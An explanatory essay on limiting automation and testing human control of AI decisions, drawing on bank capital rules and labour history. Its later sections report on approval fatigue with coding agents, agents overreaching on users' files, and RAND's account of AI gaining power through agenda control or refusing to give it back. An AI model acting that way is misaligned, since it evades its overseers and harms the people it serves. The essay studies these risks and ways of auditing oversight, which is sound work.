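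| If the bank held only | Most under the 8% risk-weighted limit | Most under the 4% leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Company loans | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Home mortgages | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Short loans to other banks | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Government bonds | No limit | $2 billion |

If the bank persuaded its supervisor that company loans deserved a weight of 25%, the risk-weighted limit would let it hold $4 billion of them, but the leverage ratio would still stop it at $2 billion. The leverage ratio is a backstop, a cruder limit that constrains a bank that has gamed the main one.

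Some people think regulators should rely much more on the crude limit. Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, made the best-known case in a 2012 speech called "The Dog and the Frisbee". A dog catches a frisbee without knowing any physics, by following a simple rule about how the frisbee moves across its view. Haldane argued that regulators should use simple rules too. Financial crises are rare, so there is too little data to estimate the thousands of parameters in banks' models, and a rule tuned closely to past crises can do worse in the next one than a rough rule.

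Looking at incentives, Behn and colleagues similarly conclude in the Cato Institute's *Limits of Model-Based Regulation* that simpler, more transparent rules would do more for financial stability. They add that only the largest banks could afford the models. Those banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the standard weights, so the complicated rule helped the firms whose failure would do the most damage.

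In 1988 the Basel Committee preferred risk weights to a simple ratio of capital to assets, partly because a simple ratio deters banks from holding safe assets. Suppose the bank in the table has $500 million of company loans and $1.5 billion of government bonds. It has reached its leverage limit, but the risk weights require only $40 million of its $80 million in capital. If it swaps $500 million of bonds for company loans, its leverage ratio stays the same and its income rises. Miran (2025), a Federal Reserve governor explaining his vote in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, objects that a binding leverage ratio "incentivizes higher risk behavior for no good reason".

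That objection holds only up to a point in the example, because the bank can swap bonds for loans only until it has $1 billion of company loans and reaches the risk-weighted limit. Each limit makes up for the other's main weakness, so a regulator can agree with Haldane about how far to trust the models and still keep the risk weights.

The invented insurer could face the same pair of rules, one limiting software to 50% of the money claimed and a backstop limiting it to 95,000 of the 100,000 claims.

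| Rule | The least that people must settle |
|---|---|
| 50% of the money | 815 claims, worth $81.5 million |
| 95,000 claims | 5,000 claims, worth $1 million |
| Both | 5,000 claims, worth about $82 million |

Under the backstop alone, the insurer would give software its largest claims, because they take reviewers the longest and each counts only once. This is like a bank swapping bonds for risky loans. With both rules, people still decide claims worth half the money, and enough of them for new reviewers to learn on.

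### American changes in 2025 and 2026

The Federal Reserve and two other US agencies found that the stricter leverage ratio for the largest banks, meant as a backstop, had in many cases become their tightest constraint and discouraged them from trading government bonds. The agencies loosened it in November 2025, and the change took effect on 1 April 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Banking Agencies Finalize the eSLR Rule, With Some Adjustments* (2025) explains that the leverage requirement is now lower than the risk-weighted one for all the largest banking groups and most of their banks.

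According to American Banker's *Regulators finalize revised leverage rule for big banks*, the change cuts the capital that the largest banking groups need by less than 2%, but cuts it by 28% for some of the banks inside them. In *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, Barr (2025), one of two governors who voted against the rule, puts the reduction at those banks at $219 billion and says that it weakens the backstop. He also doubts that the rule will make the government bond market more resilient. Miran voted for the rule but wanted to exclude government bonds and central bank reserves from the ratio altogether. That would remove the penalty on holding the safest assets, but it would also bring risk weights back into a rule that was supposed to have none.

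International rules now also include an output floor, which limits how far a bank can lower its required capital by using its own models. Its risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of the figure that the standard weights give. If the standard weights give $1 billion and the bank's models give $500 million, the bank must use $725 million, and its required capital rises from $40 million to $58 million. A bank whose loans are as safe as its models estimate must therefore hold capital against $225 million of risk it doesn't have. If the same floor had applied to the insurer's own stakes ratings, the insurer could have lowered AI's share from 64% only to 57%, which is still above the cap.

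In March 2026, American regulators proposed a stricter approach that would stop banks from using internal models for credit risk and operational risk (losses from fraud, errors and the like), according to RegAlert's summary, *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) reports that banks could still use models for market risk (trading losses), but only with a supervisor's approval for each trading desk. Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* notes that the proposal has no output floor for market risk and that other countries may loosen their own rules in response.

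The size of the capital requirement matters as well as how it is calculated. A 2023 version of the rules would have raised required capital by 9% for large banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements*. The 2026 version would raise it by 1.6% for the very largest, but the combined effect with other recent rules is a cut of 5.6% to 7.9%. Portfolio reports that banks had lobbied hard against the 2023 version and that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected to finish the rules by the end of the year. A firm that can get a limit changed has no need to game it, but an AI company facing a cap would presumably try to do both.

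### Where the analogy fails

Capital covers losses from any cause, including ones nobody foresaw, but an hour of review helps only if the reviewer spots the mistake. The insurer also can't save unused review hours from a quiet month to use after a storm, the way a bank can save profits for bad times. And it can't find 10,000 hours of experienced reviewing in a week, the way a bank can raise capital from investors.

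Bank regulators also eventually find out whether the estimates were right, because defaults are recorded. Behn and colleagues needed those records to compare estimates with defaults. A customer whose insurance claim is wrongly refused by software may give up, and the insurer's files will then make the refusal look correct. An understated error rate could therefore go unnoticed for years unless someone decides a random sample of the same claims again without seeing the software's decisions.

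Bank supervisors also had better means of checking models than an AI regulator would have at first. They could refuse to approve a model, and in Germany they delayed approval, often until they had more data. The banks' estimates were still too low in every year of the study. A new AI regulator should probably set the weights itself and let firms propose their own later, once it has a few years of checked decisions to compare them with.

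## Revising the limit as machines improve: looms, lathes and docks

Employers and unions have long argued over how many machines one worker may oversee, and they have had to settle the number again each time the machines changed.

### From two looms to seven

Cotton weaving has one of the longest records. A power loom drives a shuttle of yarn back and forth through a sheet of stretched threads. The weaver refills the shuttle, mends broken threads and watches for faults. *More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen, 2008) collects figures for American mills that made similar plain cloth. The first row is Bessen's estimate for weaving by hand.

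| Mills | Year | Looms per weaver | Yards per loom-hour | Yards per weaver-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom | 1810 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Lawrence Company, Lowell | 1835 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| Lawrence Company, Lowell | 1855 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 13 |
| Six water-powered mills | 1879 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 19 |
| Five steam-powered mills | 1879 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 25 |
| Three mills | 1901 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 37 |

The number of looms per weaver at the Lawrence Company in Massachusetts nearly doubled between 1835 and 1855, but new machines don't explain the rise. The company kept essentially the same looms throughout, and each loom made about as much cloth at the end as at the start. Bessen finds that technical improvements added at most 7% to productivity over those 20 years.

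The first big step came in 1842, when Lowell's mills gave each weaver three looms instead of two. The weavers could not keep up, so the mills slowed the looms by about 15% and took roughly a year and a half to restore the old speed. Bessen explains that the weavers had to learn to spot trouble earlier and to plan their rounds among three looms. While they learned, the mills lost about 15% of a year's output per loom.

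The mills could have given each weaver more looms earlier, but Bessen (2003) calculates in *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers* that this would not have been profitable before 1842. By then cloth had become cheap relative to wages, so the lost output cost less, and weavers were staying longer, so the mills had more time to benefit from their skill. In his model, the most profitable number of looms per weaver rises with wages and length of service and falls as the price of weaving rises. The ratio could therefore change with the labour market even when the machines stayed the same.

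The mills also cut the piece rate, the pay for each length of cloth, in stages by a total of 28%. A weaver who made 50% more cloth then earned 8% more than before (1.5 × 0.72 = 1.08). If the mills had paid that rate while the looms still ran 15% slow, she would have earned about 8% less than before.

Some historians have called this simple exploitation, with weavers working harder under pressure. Bessen replies that extra effort should have raised output most in the first months, when the piece rate was still high, but output per loom fell. His evidence for learning is strong, but payroll records cover only cloth and pay, not how tired the weavers were. No rule protected the weavers. The owners chose the number of looms, and a walkout over pay in 1834 had failed.

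### Why faster looms and better looms pull in opposite directions

In Bessen's model, a loom's interruptions depend on the number of picks, or passes of the shuttle. The shuttle runs out of yarn after about 960 picks, and one of the stretched threads breaks about every 6,000. At 130 picks a minute, a loom needs a new shuttle every 7.4 minutes and a thread breaks every 46 minutes. At 190 picks a minute, these intervals fall to about 5 and 32 minutes, so each loom takes 46% more of the weaver's time. A limit of six looms would have to fall to about four to keep the weaver's workload the same.

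Before mills adopted the weft fork, a loom kept running after its yarn had snapped, and the weaver had to wind it back, sometimes by hundreds of passes of the shuttle. The weft fork stopped the loom at once, so one person could mind more looms with less effort.

A limit on looms alone therefore becomes too loose when machines speed up and too strict when they become more reliable. Firms can also get around it by running the machines faster, as British mills did when unions resisted more looms per weaver, according to an early-twentieth-century account that Bessen cites.

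### Four looms in Lancashire

By custom, weavers in Lancashire's cotton mills ran four looms each. Socialist Standard's *Aggressive Lancashire Capitalists* (1912) says that a weaver with six looms needed a "tenter", or helper. Six looms per weaver could therefore mean three per person.

The custom mainly protected jobs, since mills could make the same cloth with half the weavers if each ran eight looms. Fear of job losses grew as export markets collapsed. Cottontown's *Crisis in the Industry*, a local history, puts unemployment in the weaving town of Blackburn at 52% in June 1930.

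In 1929 employers and unions agreed to test eight looms per weaver in Burnley. Socialist Standard's *What the Cotton Lock-out Means* reprints one weavers' union's account of the terms. The test would last a year at ten firms, on no more than 4% of the looms. Those looms would run more slowly, use better yarn and make only one kind of cloth. Either side could end the system afterwards.

According to the union, the employers soon sped the looms up, returned to inferior yarn and made other cloths. When its representatives asked for results, they were given records they could make "neither head nor tail of". This account comes from one side, in a partisan paper, but the government had no better information. Hansard (1930), the official record of debates, records that the minister had no detailed results four days after the test ended. The published terms did not provide for an independent observer,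 so although the weavers could count their looms, they could not easily prove what had happened to speeds or yarn.

Employers tried to force the change with a lockout early in 1931, but it failed after four weeks and they stopped the Burnley experiment, according to Papers Past's *Peace in Industry*. Individual mills then made their own arrangements, and in June 1932 the employers ended the county-wide agreement on wages and hours. *The Calling of the 1932 Cotton Strike* reports that more than 150,000 workers went on strike that summer. The September settlement cut wages by about 8.5%, according to Socialist Standard's *The Dispute in the Textile Trades*.

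The unions then accepted six looms per weaver for certain kinds of cloth. The Spectator's *More Looms to a Weaver* (1932) reports that their delegates voted for the change by 104 to 40. The two sides signed in the last days of December, according to the Manawatu Times' *End of Four Years' Industrial Strife* (1932). Weavers would take home about 20% more for running 50% more looms, so pay per loom fell by a fifth. Some mills kept four looms per weaver but paid the new six-loom rates. If those rates were a fifth lower per loom, weavers at these mills earned a fifth less for the same work.

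Employers who honoured the deal now had to compete with rivals who did not. Lord Rochester told the House of Lords that mills had used the new system to undercut one another on wages (Hansard, 1934). Parliament passed a law in 1934 that let the minister make agreed wage rates binding on every employer if organisations representing a majority on each side asked. Employers had to keep wage records and faced fines of up to £10 for each offence. The labour minister told the Commons that there would be no government inspectors, so the industry had to enforce the law itself (Hansard, 1934). The law fixed what employers paid for weaving but left the number of looms to negotiation, so it was closer to a minimum price than to a cap.

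Neither four looms per weaver nor six lasted as the standard. Automatic looms that let one weaver mind 20 to 25 had been built in Blackburn since 1903, but few mills there wanted them while trade was falling and weavers' wages were low. Mills installed large numbers between 1948 and 1950, when they were short of workers. Bowden and Higgins (1999) argue in *'Productivity on the Cheap'?* that the industry had given up schemes with more long-term promise for modest ones because both sides wanted to keep cooperating. If so, bargaining over the old looms may have delayed the switch to automatic ones, which made the bargain irrelevant.

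### The American stretch-out

American mill workers called the same practice the stretch-out. It helped cause the southern textile strikes of 1929, including the one at Gastonia, North Carolina. It also helped cause the national textile strike of September 1934, which several hundred thousand workers joined. The 1934 strike collapsed after about three weeks without a settlement from the employers. Federal mediators recommended that mills stop increasing workloads for a few months while officials studied how to set them.

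In an oral history held by Columbia University, Frances Perkins, the US labour secretary at the time, described a worker with twenty looms who had one broken thread to mend every fifteen minutes. She did not think this was too great a strain. The real grievance, she said, was that wages bore no relation to the number of looms.

Her figures show that counting interruptions can understate a worker's load. Each loom breaks a thread every five hours. If a thread takes a minute to mend, the worker spends only 7% of the time mending, and the fan-out formula would allow about 300 looms. But Perkins also mentions that the worker had to keep walking back and forth to check the looms. This was most of the job, and it grew with the number of looms even if nothing broke.

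### One man, one machine

In the 1890s, British engineering employers were installing turret lathes, milling machines and other tools that cut metal for long stretches without adjustment. They wanted one man to mind several of these machines, or a less skilled man to mind one. Many members of the Amalgamated Society of Engineers, the main craft union for skilled engineers, insisted on one man to one machine.

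The rule protected jobs and the pay attached to a craft more than it prevented accidents or errors. It was easy to check, since any union member in the workshop could see who stood at which machine. But it assumed that each machine needed constant attention. If a lathe cuts for 20 minutes and takes five to reload, the fan-out formula gives five lathes per person.

In July 1897 a dispute over the eight-hour day in London set off a national lockout, which the employers also used to settle the dispute over machines. The union gave in at the end of January 1898. The settlement let employers decide who would work their machines and on what conditions, so the ratio ended and the union got nothing in return. By then the union could no longer bargain over the rule, but offering to give it up earlier might not have won better terms, because the employers wanted control of the workshop as well as cheaper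 labour.

### Selling the rules on the docks

Dockworkers on the US Pacific coast sold their work rules. Their union had won a minimum size for work gangs and a limit of 2,100 pounds on a sling load, the cargo a crane lifts at once. Other rules required dockworkers to unload and reload cargo that had arrived ready to lift. The weight limit was partly about safety and effort, while the rules on gangs and double handling mostly preserved work. Dockworkers could check on the spot whether all of these rules were being followed.

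In the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960, the union gave up most of these job-protecting rules but kept the right to object to unsafe or excessively heavy work. In return, the employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years to fund early retirement and to guarantee established dockers a minimum weekly pay if machines took their work. Newer dockers without full registration did not get the guarantee, though they would also have to work under the new methods.

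The union sold the weight limit at a good time. Shipping containers soon replaced most loose cargo, and a 20-tonne container weighs as much as 21 of the old sling loads, so the limit would have meant little within a decade, however firmly the union had defended it. The argument continued after the sale, and in 1971 West Coast dockers struck for the first time since 1948, partly over who would handle the containers.

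Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts have taken a different approach. They went on strike for three days in October 2024, won a wage rise of about 62% over six years, and ratified the full contract in February 2025. It runs until September 2030, bars equipment that works with no human involvement, and allows semi-automated equipment under conditions. According to press summaries, one condition is that there must be at least one union worker for each additional crane of certain kinds, which is the engineers' old ratio applied to new machines. The union can easily check this by comparing cranes with the staff list. The rule will protect jobs whether or not a crane needs a full-time operator, so it gives the union something valuable to trade in 2030.

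### Three ways to revise a figure

The 1934 cotton law would lapse after three years unless Parliament renewed it, and either side could end a wage order sooner on three months' notice. A deadline makes somebody review the figure, whereas China's robotaxi ratio may no longer match practice on its roads. But the length of the term has to suit the machine. Three years was reasonable for looms that mills kept for decades, but it would be far too long for a cap on inference compute, because more efficient software could loosen the cap about 16-fold in that time. The law must also specify what happens if nobody agrees on a new figure. Firms that want no limit have a reason to stall if the limit lapses, and those who gain from a strict limit have a reason to stall if the old figure stays in force.

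A formula can adjust the limit without waiting for a set date. If an overseer should be busy for no more than 70% of each hour, the limit is 42 minutes divided by the minutes of attention each machine needs per hour. The formula might work as follows for a hypothetical AI agent.

| Change to the agent | Tasks an hour | Minutes of attention per task | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 7 |
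| Works twice as fast | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Needs half as much help per task | 2 | 1.5 | 14 |
| Both | 4 | 1.5 | 7 |
| Asks for help half as often, with no other improvement | 2 | 1.5 | 14 |

The formula accounts for the differences in speed and reliability that make a fixed number of looms meaningless. But it can't be used to distinguish the third row from the last row unless someone also inspects work that agents finished without asking.

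The people being measured also change. In the published version of his study, *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (2012), Bessen found that better weavers spent less time monitoring their looms. A formula fitted in the summer of 1842 would have set the limit too low for the weavers of 1844. At Burnley, if the union's account is right, measurements taken on slow looms with good yarn would have set it too high for ordinary production. The regulator should therefore measure experienced overseers on ordinary work, and measure again whenever a firm changes its model or raises its speed.

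Bargaining draws on knowledge that regulators lack, such as the weavers' knowledge of which cloths broke their threads. It also lets workers share the savings, as the Pacific dockers did. But employers and workers can also agree to a deal that harms other people. Suppose the invented insurer's 20 reviewers each cost $60,000 a year and spend 18 minutes on each of the 10,000 larger claims. Halving the staff would save $600,000 a year. The insurer could give a $10,000 raise to each of the ten who stay and $50,000 to each of the ten who leave, and recover the whole cost within a year. Both sides would gain, but the customers, who had no part in the bargaining, would get nine minutes of attention per claim instead of 18.

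Workers can reasonably sell a limit that exists to protect their jobs, because they are the ones who lose when it goes. Where a limit protects customers or the public, a regulator could set a ceiling based on measured workloads, with an expiry date of perhaps a year and a stricter ceiling that takes effect if nobody renews it. The insurer and its reviewers could then bargain over pay and staffing below that ceiling.

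## Testing whether the number tracks human control

A cap on automation is a proxy for whether people still control what happens, which is harder to measure. A person controls a machine's decision if she could notice that it was wrong, understand why, refuse it, and reverse it after it took effect. The EU AI Act similarly expects overseers to spot anomalies, resist the habit of trusting the machine, interpret its output, and override or reverse it (summarised in Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026). These duties start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. *Regulating AI Agents* considers them ill-suited to agents that firms build to work largely without people.

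The invented insurer can satisfy a cap without giving anyone these abilities. If its 20 reviewers sign all 100,000 claims that the software prepares each month, AI's share of signed decisions is 0%, but the reviewers have only 1.8 minutes for each claim. If they take only the 10,000 larger claims, they have 18 minutes for each, but AI's share is 90%. A 50% cap on AI's share would permit the first arrangement but forbid the second, which gives reviewers more time per claim. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, similarly warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. They would let machines do more only where evidence shows that people can detect failures and recover from them.

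### A signature every 1.2 seconds

Many US states require a doctor at the insurance company to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, had a program that checked whether the tests and treatments on a claim were on its accepted list for the patient's diagnosis. If they weren't, the program sent the claim to a company doctor to refuse. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 requests for payment at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that pace.

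Counting signatures would have shown that people made every refusal. But a doctor can't notice a mistake in a file she hasn't opened, so her power to disagree with the software gave her very little control. Patients had to appeal to get a refusal reversed, and Cigna expected only 5% to do so. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for his $350 blood test. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

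Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. The evidence against Cigna comes from internal documents and former employees, several of them anonymous. However, Alan Muney, the former executive who developed the system, said on the record that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

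In March 2025 a federal judge let part of a class action against Cigna proceed, noting that the company's own requirements called for a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News. The case's current status is unclear. Georgetown Law's *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corporation et al* lists a dismissal order on 13 August 2026. But the later *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp 2026.08.24 JOINT STIPULATION* (2026) describes document searches still under way and depositions shared with a second class action, so the order may cover only part of the case.

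### Approving what an agent asks to do

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, and each request gives a person the formal power to refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

Anthropic also tested how much attention people pay to requests to approve commands. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

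Anthropic published this result to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in a low figure. The testers also had no files of their own at risk, and a developer at work might be more careful. But the stakes were equally low throughout the study, so they don't explain why the rate fell as requests accumulated.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that people do refuse when they have something they can judge. Many requests give them too little information for that. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks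 routine, but approving it authorises any code inside that file.

People can also approve every step of a task they would have refused as a whole. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Each action may be harmless alone, but together they could leak confidential data.

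Writing rules in advance may not help much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions. Participants approved each action themselves, left the review to an AI model, or wrote rules about which consequences were acceptable. The rules could settle a request or send it back to the user. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions during the run.

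A long record of approvals is poor evidence of what someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. A tool that treats past approvals as a standing preference may therefore give agents more freedom because their users were tired.

### Reviewing more code with the same people

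Developers have mostly moved their checking to the end of the job. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it work. They took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct because it passed its tests. Reviewing was hard because they had not written the code. One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. How closely they checked varied with the stakes, from a developer who read every line of serious work to one who let agents run freely on prototypes.

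*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed a company with a mandate to double output using AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can check before merging) rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of developers reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

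By these figures, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 68/89). A floor on the number of human reviews would have shown a large improvement, and a cap on AI's share would have shown a moderate decline. Neither would have shown that approvals without comment roughly doubled. The shares of changes that the company merged and later reverted stayed stable, so the lighter review may have done little harm, but a company reverts a change only after somebody notices a fault in it.

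Official definitions of review can be very loose. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts a pull request as human-reviewed if anyone other than its author reviewed it within eight weeks, so a one-word review would qualify. It therefore also measures reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code, a rate that fell during the study period. The rate may have fallen partly because AI writes longer changes, but the drop does suggest that reviewers give each line less attention.

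Leaving a change unreviewed can be a reasonable choice. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the typical project merges almost nothing without review. Projects that skip some reviews merge 69% of agents' test changes without review but only 25% of their bug fixes, which suggests that they choose what to check by risk. A share cap that treated all changes alike would penalise this choice.

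### Who could settle the matter

The legal power to refuse also depends on who else can decide. Moon and Boudreaux, of the American research organisation RAND, study this with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle an outcome by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how the decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

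Suppose the insurer has a committee of five that decides disputed claims by majority vote. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten minimal coalitions.

| Members | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AI systems | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AI systems | 0 | 9 | 1 |

When two of the committee's five members are AI, the three people can outvote them, and the AI members need at least one person's vote to settle a claim. When three members are AI, they can settle every claim by themselves, and the two people can't settle any without an AI member's vote. The committee's size and voting rule haven't changed, and people still belong to nine of the ten possible three-member majorities.

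Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which people lose this power. People can leave the deciding group, as when the committee shrinks from five people to three and any two can then settle a claim. AI systems can join the group, as in the table. AI can also control the agenda by shaping which options reach the people who decide. The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice, and that coalition could be one AI system.

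They recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for people in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. The minimum would depend on how much legitimacy and reversibility each area needs. Such a requirement can also cap the number of AI members. If every decisive coalition on the insurer's committee had to include a person, AI could hold at most two of the five seats.

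Agenda control would not breach such a cap. Suppose all five members are people, and software prepares three possible offers of $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000 on a $100,000 claim. A full reading of the file would support $90,000. All ten minimal coalitions still consist only of people, and AI has no vote, so every head count and share is unchanged. But nobody can vote for $90,000 because nobody knows it is an option. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the subtlest of the three mechanisms and practically invisible. He suggests watching how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how widely AI's authority extends. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decision-making.

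The model also depends on correctly identifying who is decisive in practice. On paper, each Cigna doctor was a decisive coalition of one, so an auditor working from the organisation chart would have concluded that people were in full control.

### A test in four parts

An auditor could test control directly by measuring time per case, override rates, responses to planted errors, and people's ability to take work back.

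An auditor can calculate the time spent on each case from logs of when the reviewer opened and closed the file. The average can hide cursory reviews. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each of 450 claims and 162 minutes on each of the other 50 averages 18 minutes per claim, but has barely looked at 90% of them. The auditor should therefore measure the fraction of claims that got enough time for someone to read the file. A low fraction is strong evidence of nominal oversight, as at Cigna, but a high one shows only that control was possible, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

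The override rate is the share of the software's proposals that people change. A low rate may mean careless reviewers or good software. Suppose two insurers each review 10,000 claims, and neither ever overrides a correct proposal.

| | Proposals that are wrong | Wrong ones that reviewers catch | Override rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful reviewers | 2% | 75% | 1.5% | 50 |
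| Poor software, careless reviewers | 15% | 10% | 1.5% | 1,350 |

Setting a minimum override rate would make things worse, because reviewers could meet it by changing correct decisions. But the auditor can interpret the override rate after measuring what share of errors reviewers catch. If they catch 75% of errors and override 1.5% of proposals, about 2% of proposals were wrong.

To measure that, the auditor mixes claims with known errors into the reviewers' ordinary work, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. If the reviewers catch 150 of 200 planted errors, the catch rate is 75%, plus or minus 6 points (1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/200)). Halving that margin would take 800 planted errors. With 20 reviewers, each sees only ten of the 200 errors, so the margin for one person is about 27 points. The result therefore measures the department and shouldn't be used to set individual bonuses.

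The auditor should write the errors, because the insurer would have a reason to choose obvious ones. The errors should include wrong refusals as well as wrong payments, and cases like the database and the email, where every step looks fine. Some should come late in the day, since Anthropic's testers became much less careful as they went on. The auditor must withdraw each planted claim before any money moves. Reviewers who know about the test may be more alert than usual, so the measured rate is probably somewhat too high if the tests are rare.

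A regulator could use the same test to choose the limit. These results are invented.

| Claims per reviewer a month | Minutes per claim | Planted errors caught, out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 18 | 150 | 75% ± 6 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 130 | 65% ± 7 |
| 5,000 | 1.8 | 30 | 15% ± 5 |

The difference between 500 and 1,000 claims is only slightly larger than chance could produce, so the regulator would need more data before insisting on 500. The case against 5,000 is clearer, though it depends on what the limit is for. At 5,000 claims each, the reviewers see all 100,000 claims instead of 10,000. If the software is wrong equally often on every size of claim, they catch twice as many errors as they would by reviewing only the larger claims carefully, but those errors are worth less than a quarter as much.

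Planted errors test whether reviewers notice and reject them, but a reviewer can reject a claim because it looks odd without understanding it. For a few claims, the auditor could ask her to explain her decision without the software's summary and say what fact would have changed it. To test for agenda control, the auditor could have experienced reviewers work out the right offer on 100 claims without seeing the software's options. If the software had left out their answer for 30 of those claims, the people choosing among its options had much less control than their votes suggested.

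### Taking the work back

The last part is a drill in which the insurer switches the software off for a week. About 5,000 claims arrive each working day, and 20 reviewers working 7.5 hours can settle 500 at 18 minutes each. That is just enough for the larger claims, so 22,500 small ones would pile up in five days. The insurer could pay all of these without review, which would cost only about $225,000 more than usual if the software normally refuses 5% of small claims. The drill would show whether anyone had thought of this and had the authority to do it.

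The auditor should record how long the reviewers take to reach a normal pace and have someone else recheck a sample of their decisions. She should also pick 50 decisions from the previous month, ask the insurer to undo them, and count how many customers end up with the right amount of money, because a button marked "reverse" may only change a database entry.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to take control back: they may have lost the skills, AI may be too deeply embedded to remove cheaply, or the AI systems in charge may not give power back. A drill tests for lost skills and the cost of removal, but not for AI systems refusing to give power back, because the insurer's software does not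 resist being switched off.

Firms would need to repeat all these tests, because overseers may get worse at the job over time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who mainly approve a machine's work lose the skills they need to correct it. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 account of the irony of automation, that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operators are to step in when it matters. Their paper relies on earlier research and reports no new experiment. They recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and keeping up their practice. A firm could test whether rotation works by planting errors before and after it starts and comparing how many the overseers catch.

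### The case for a crude number

Someone could reasonably object that all this is too elaborate, and that a crude number everyone can see works better than a standard nobody can measure. The Cigna case supports the objection. California already required insurers to base decisions on a "thorough, fair and objective investigation", and some Cigna executives wondered whether their system met such laws. The company's lawyers approved it, and it ran for more than a decade. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many claims each had handled. If the law had allowed each doctor 500 refusals a month, the doctor who signed about 60,000 in one month would have signed about 120 times the limit, and an inspector could have proved it from one spreadsheet. The daily limit on Pap smears began without scientific backing, and one expert still credits it with much of the improvement in screening.

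Crude numbers have other advantages. Workers and journalists can check them without the firm's help, whereas testing reviewers with planted errors requires access to its systems. That test would also need a pass mark, which is another number somebody has to choose, and firms would train their reviewers to spot the kinds of error that auditors usually plant.

The choice of number mattered at Cigna. A cap on AI's share of signed decisions would have been as visible as a limit on refusals per doctor, but Cigna would have passed it with a score of 0% because doctors signed the refusals. A firm or regulator can often find out in advance which number tracks human control by testing a few workplaces. It can then enforce that simple number every day and repeat the tests once a year to see whether it still works.

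Testing takes up a larger share of reviewers' time at small firms. Reviewing 200 planted claims at 18 minutes each takes 60 hours, which is 2% of a month's work for 20 reviewers but 20% for two. A regulator could instead plant 20 errors at each of ten small insurers. Each insurer's result would have a margin of error of about 19 points, too wide to judge that insurer, but the combined rate would have a margin of about 6 points, which is enough to set a common limit on claims per reviewer.
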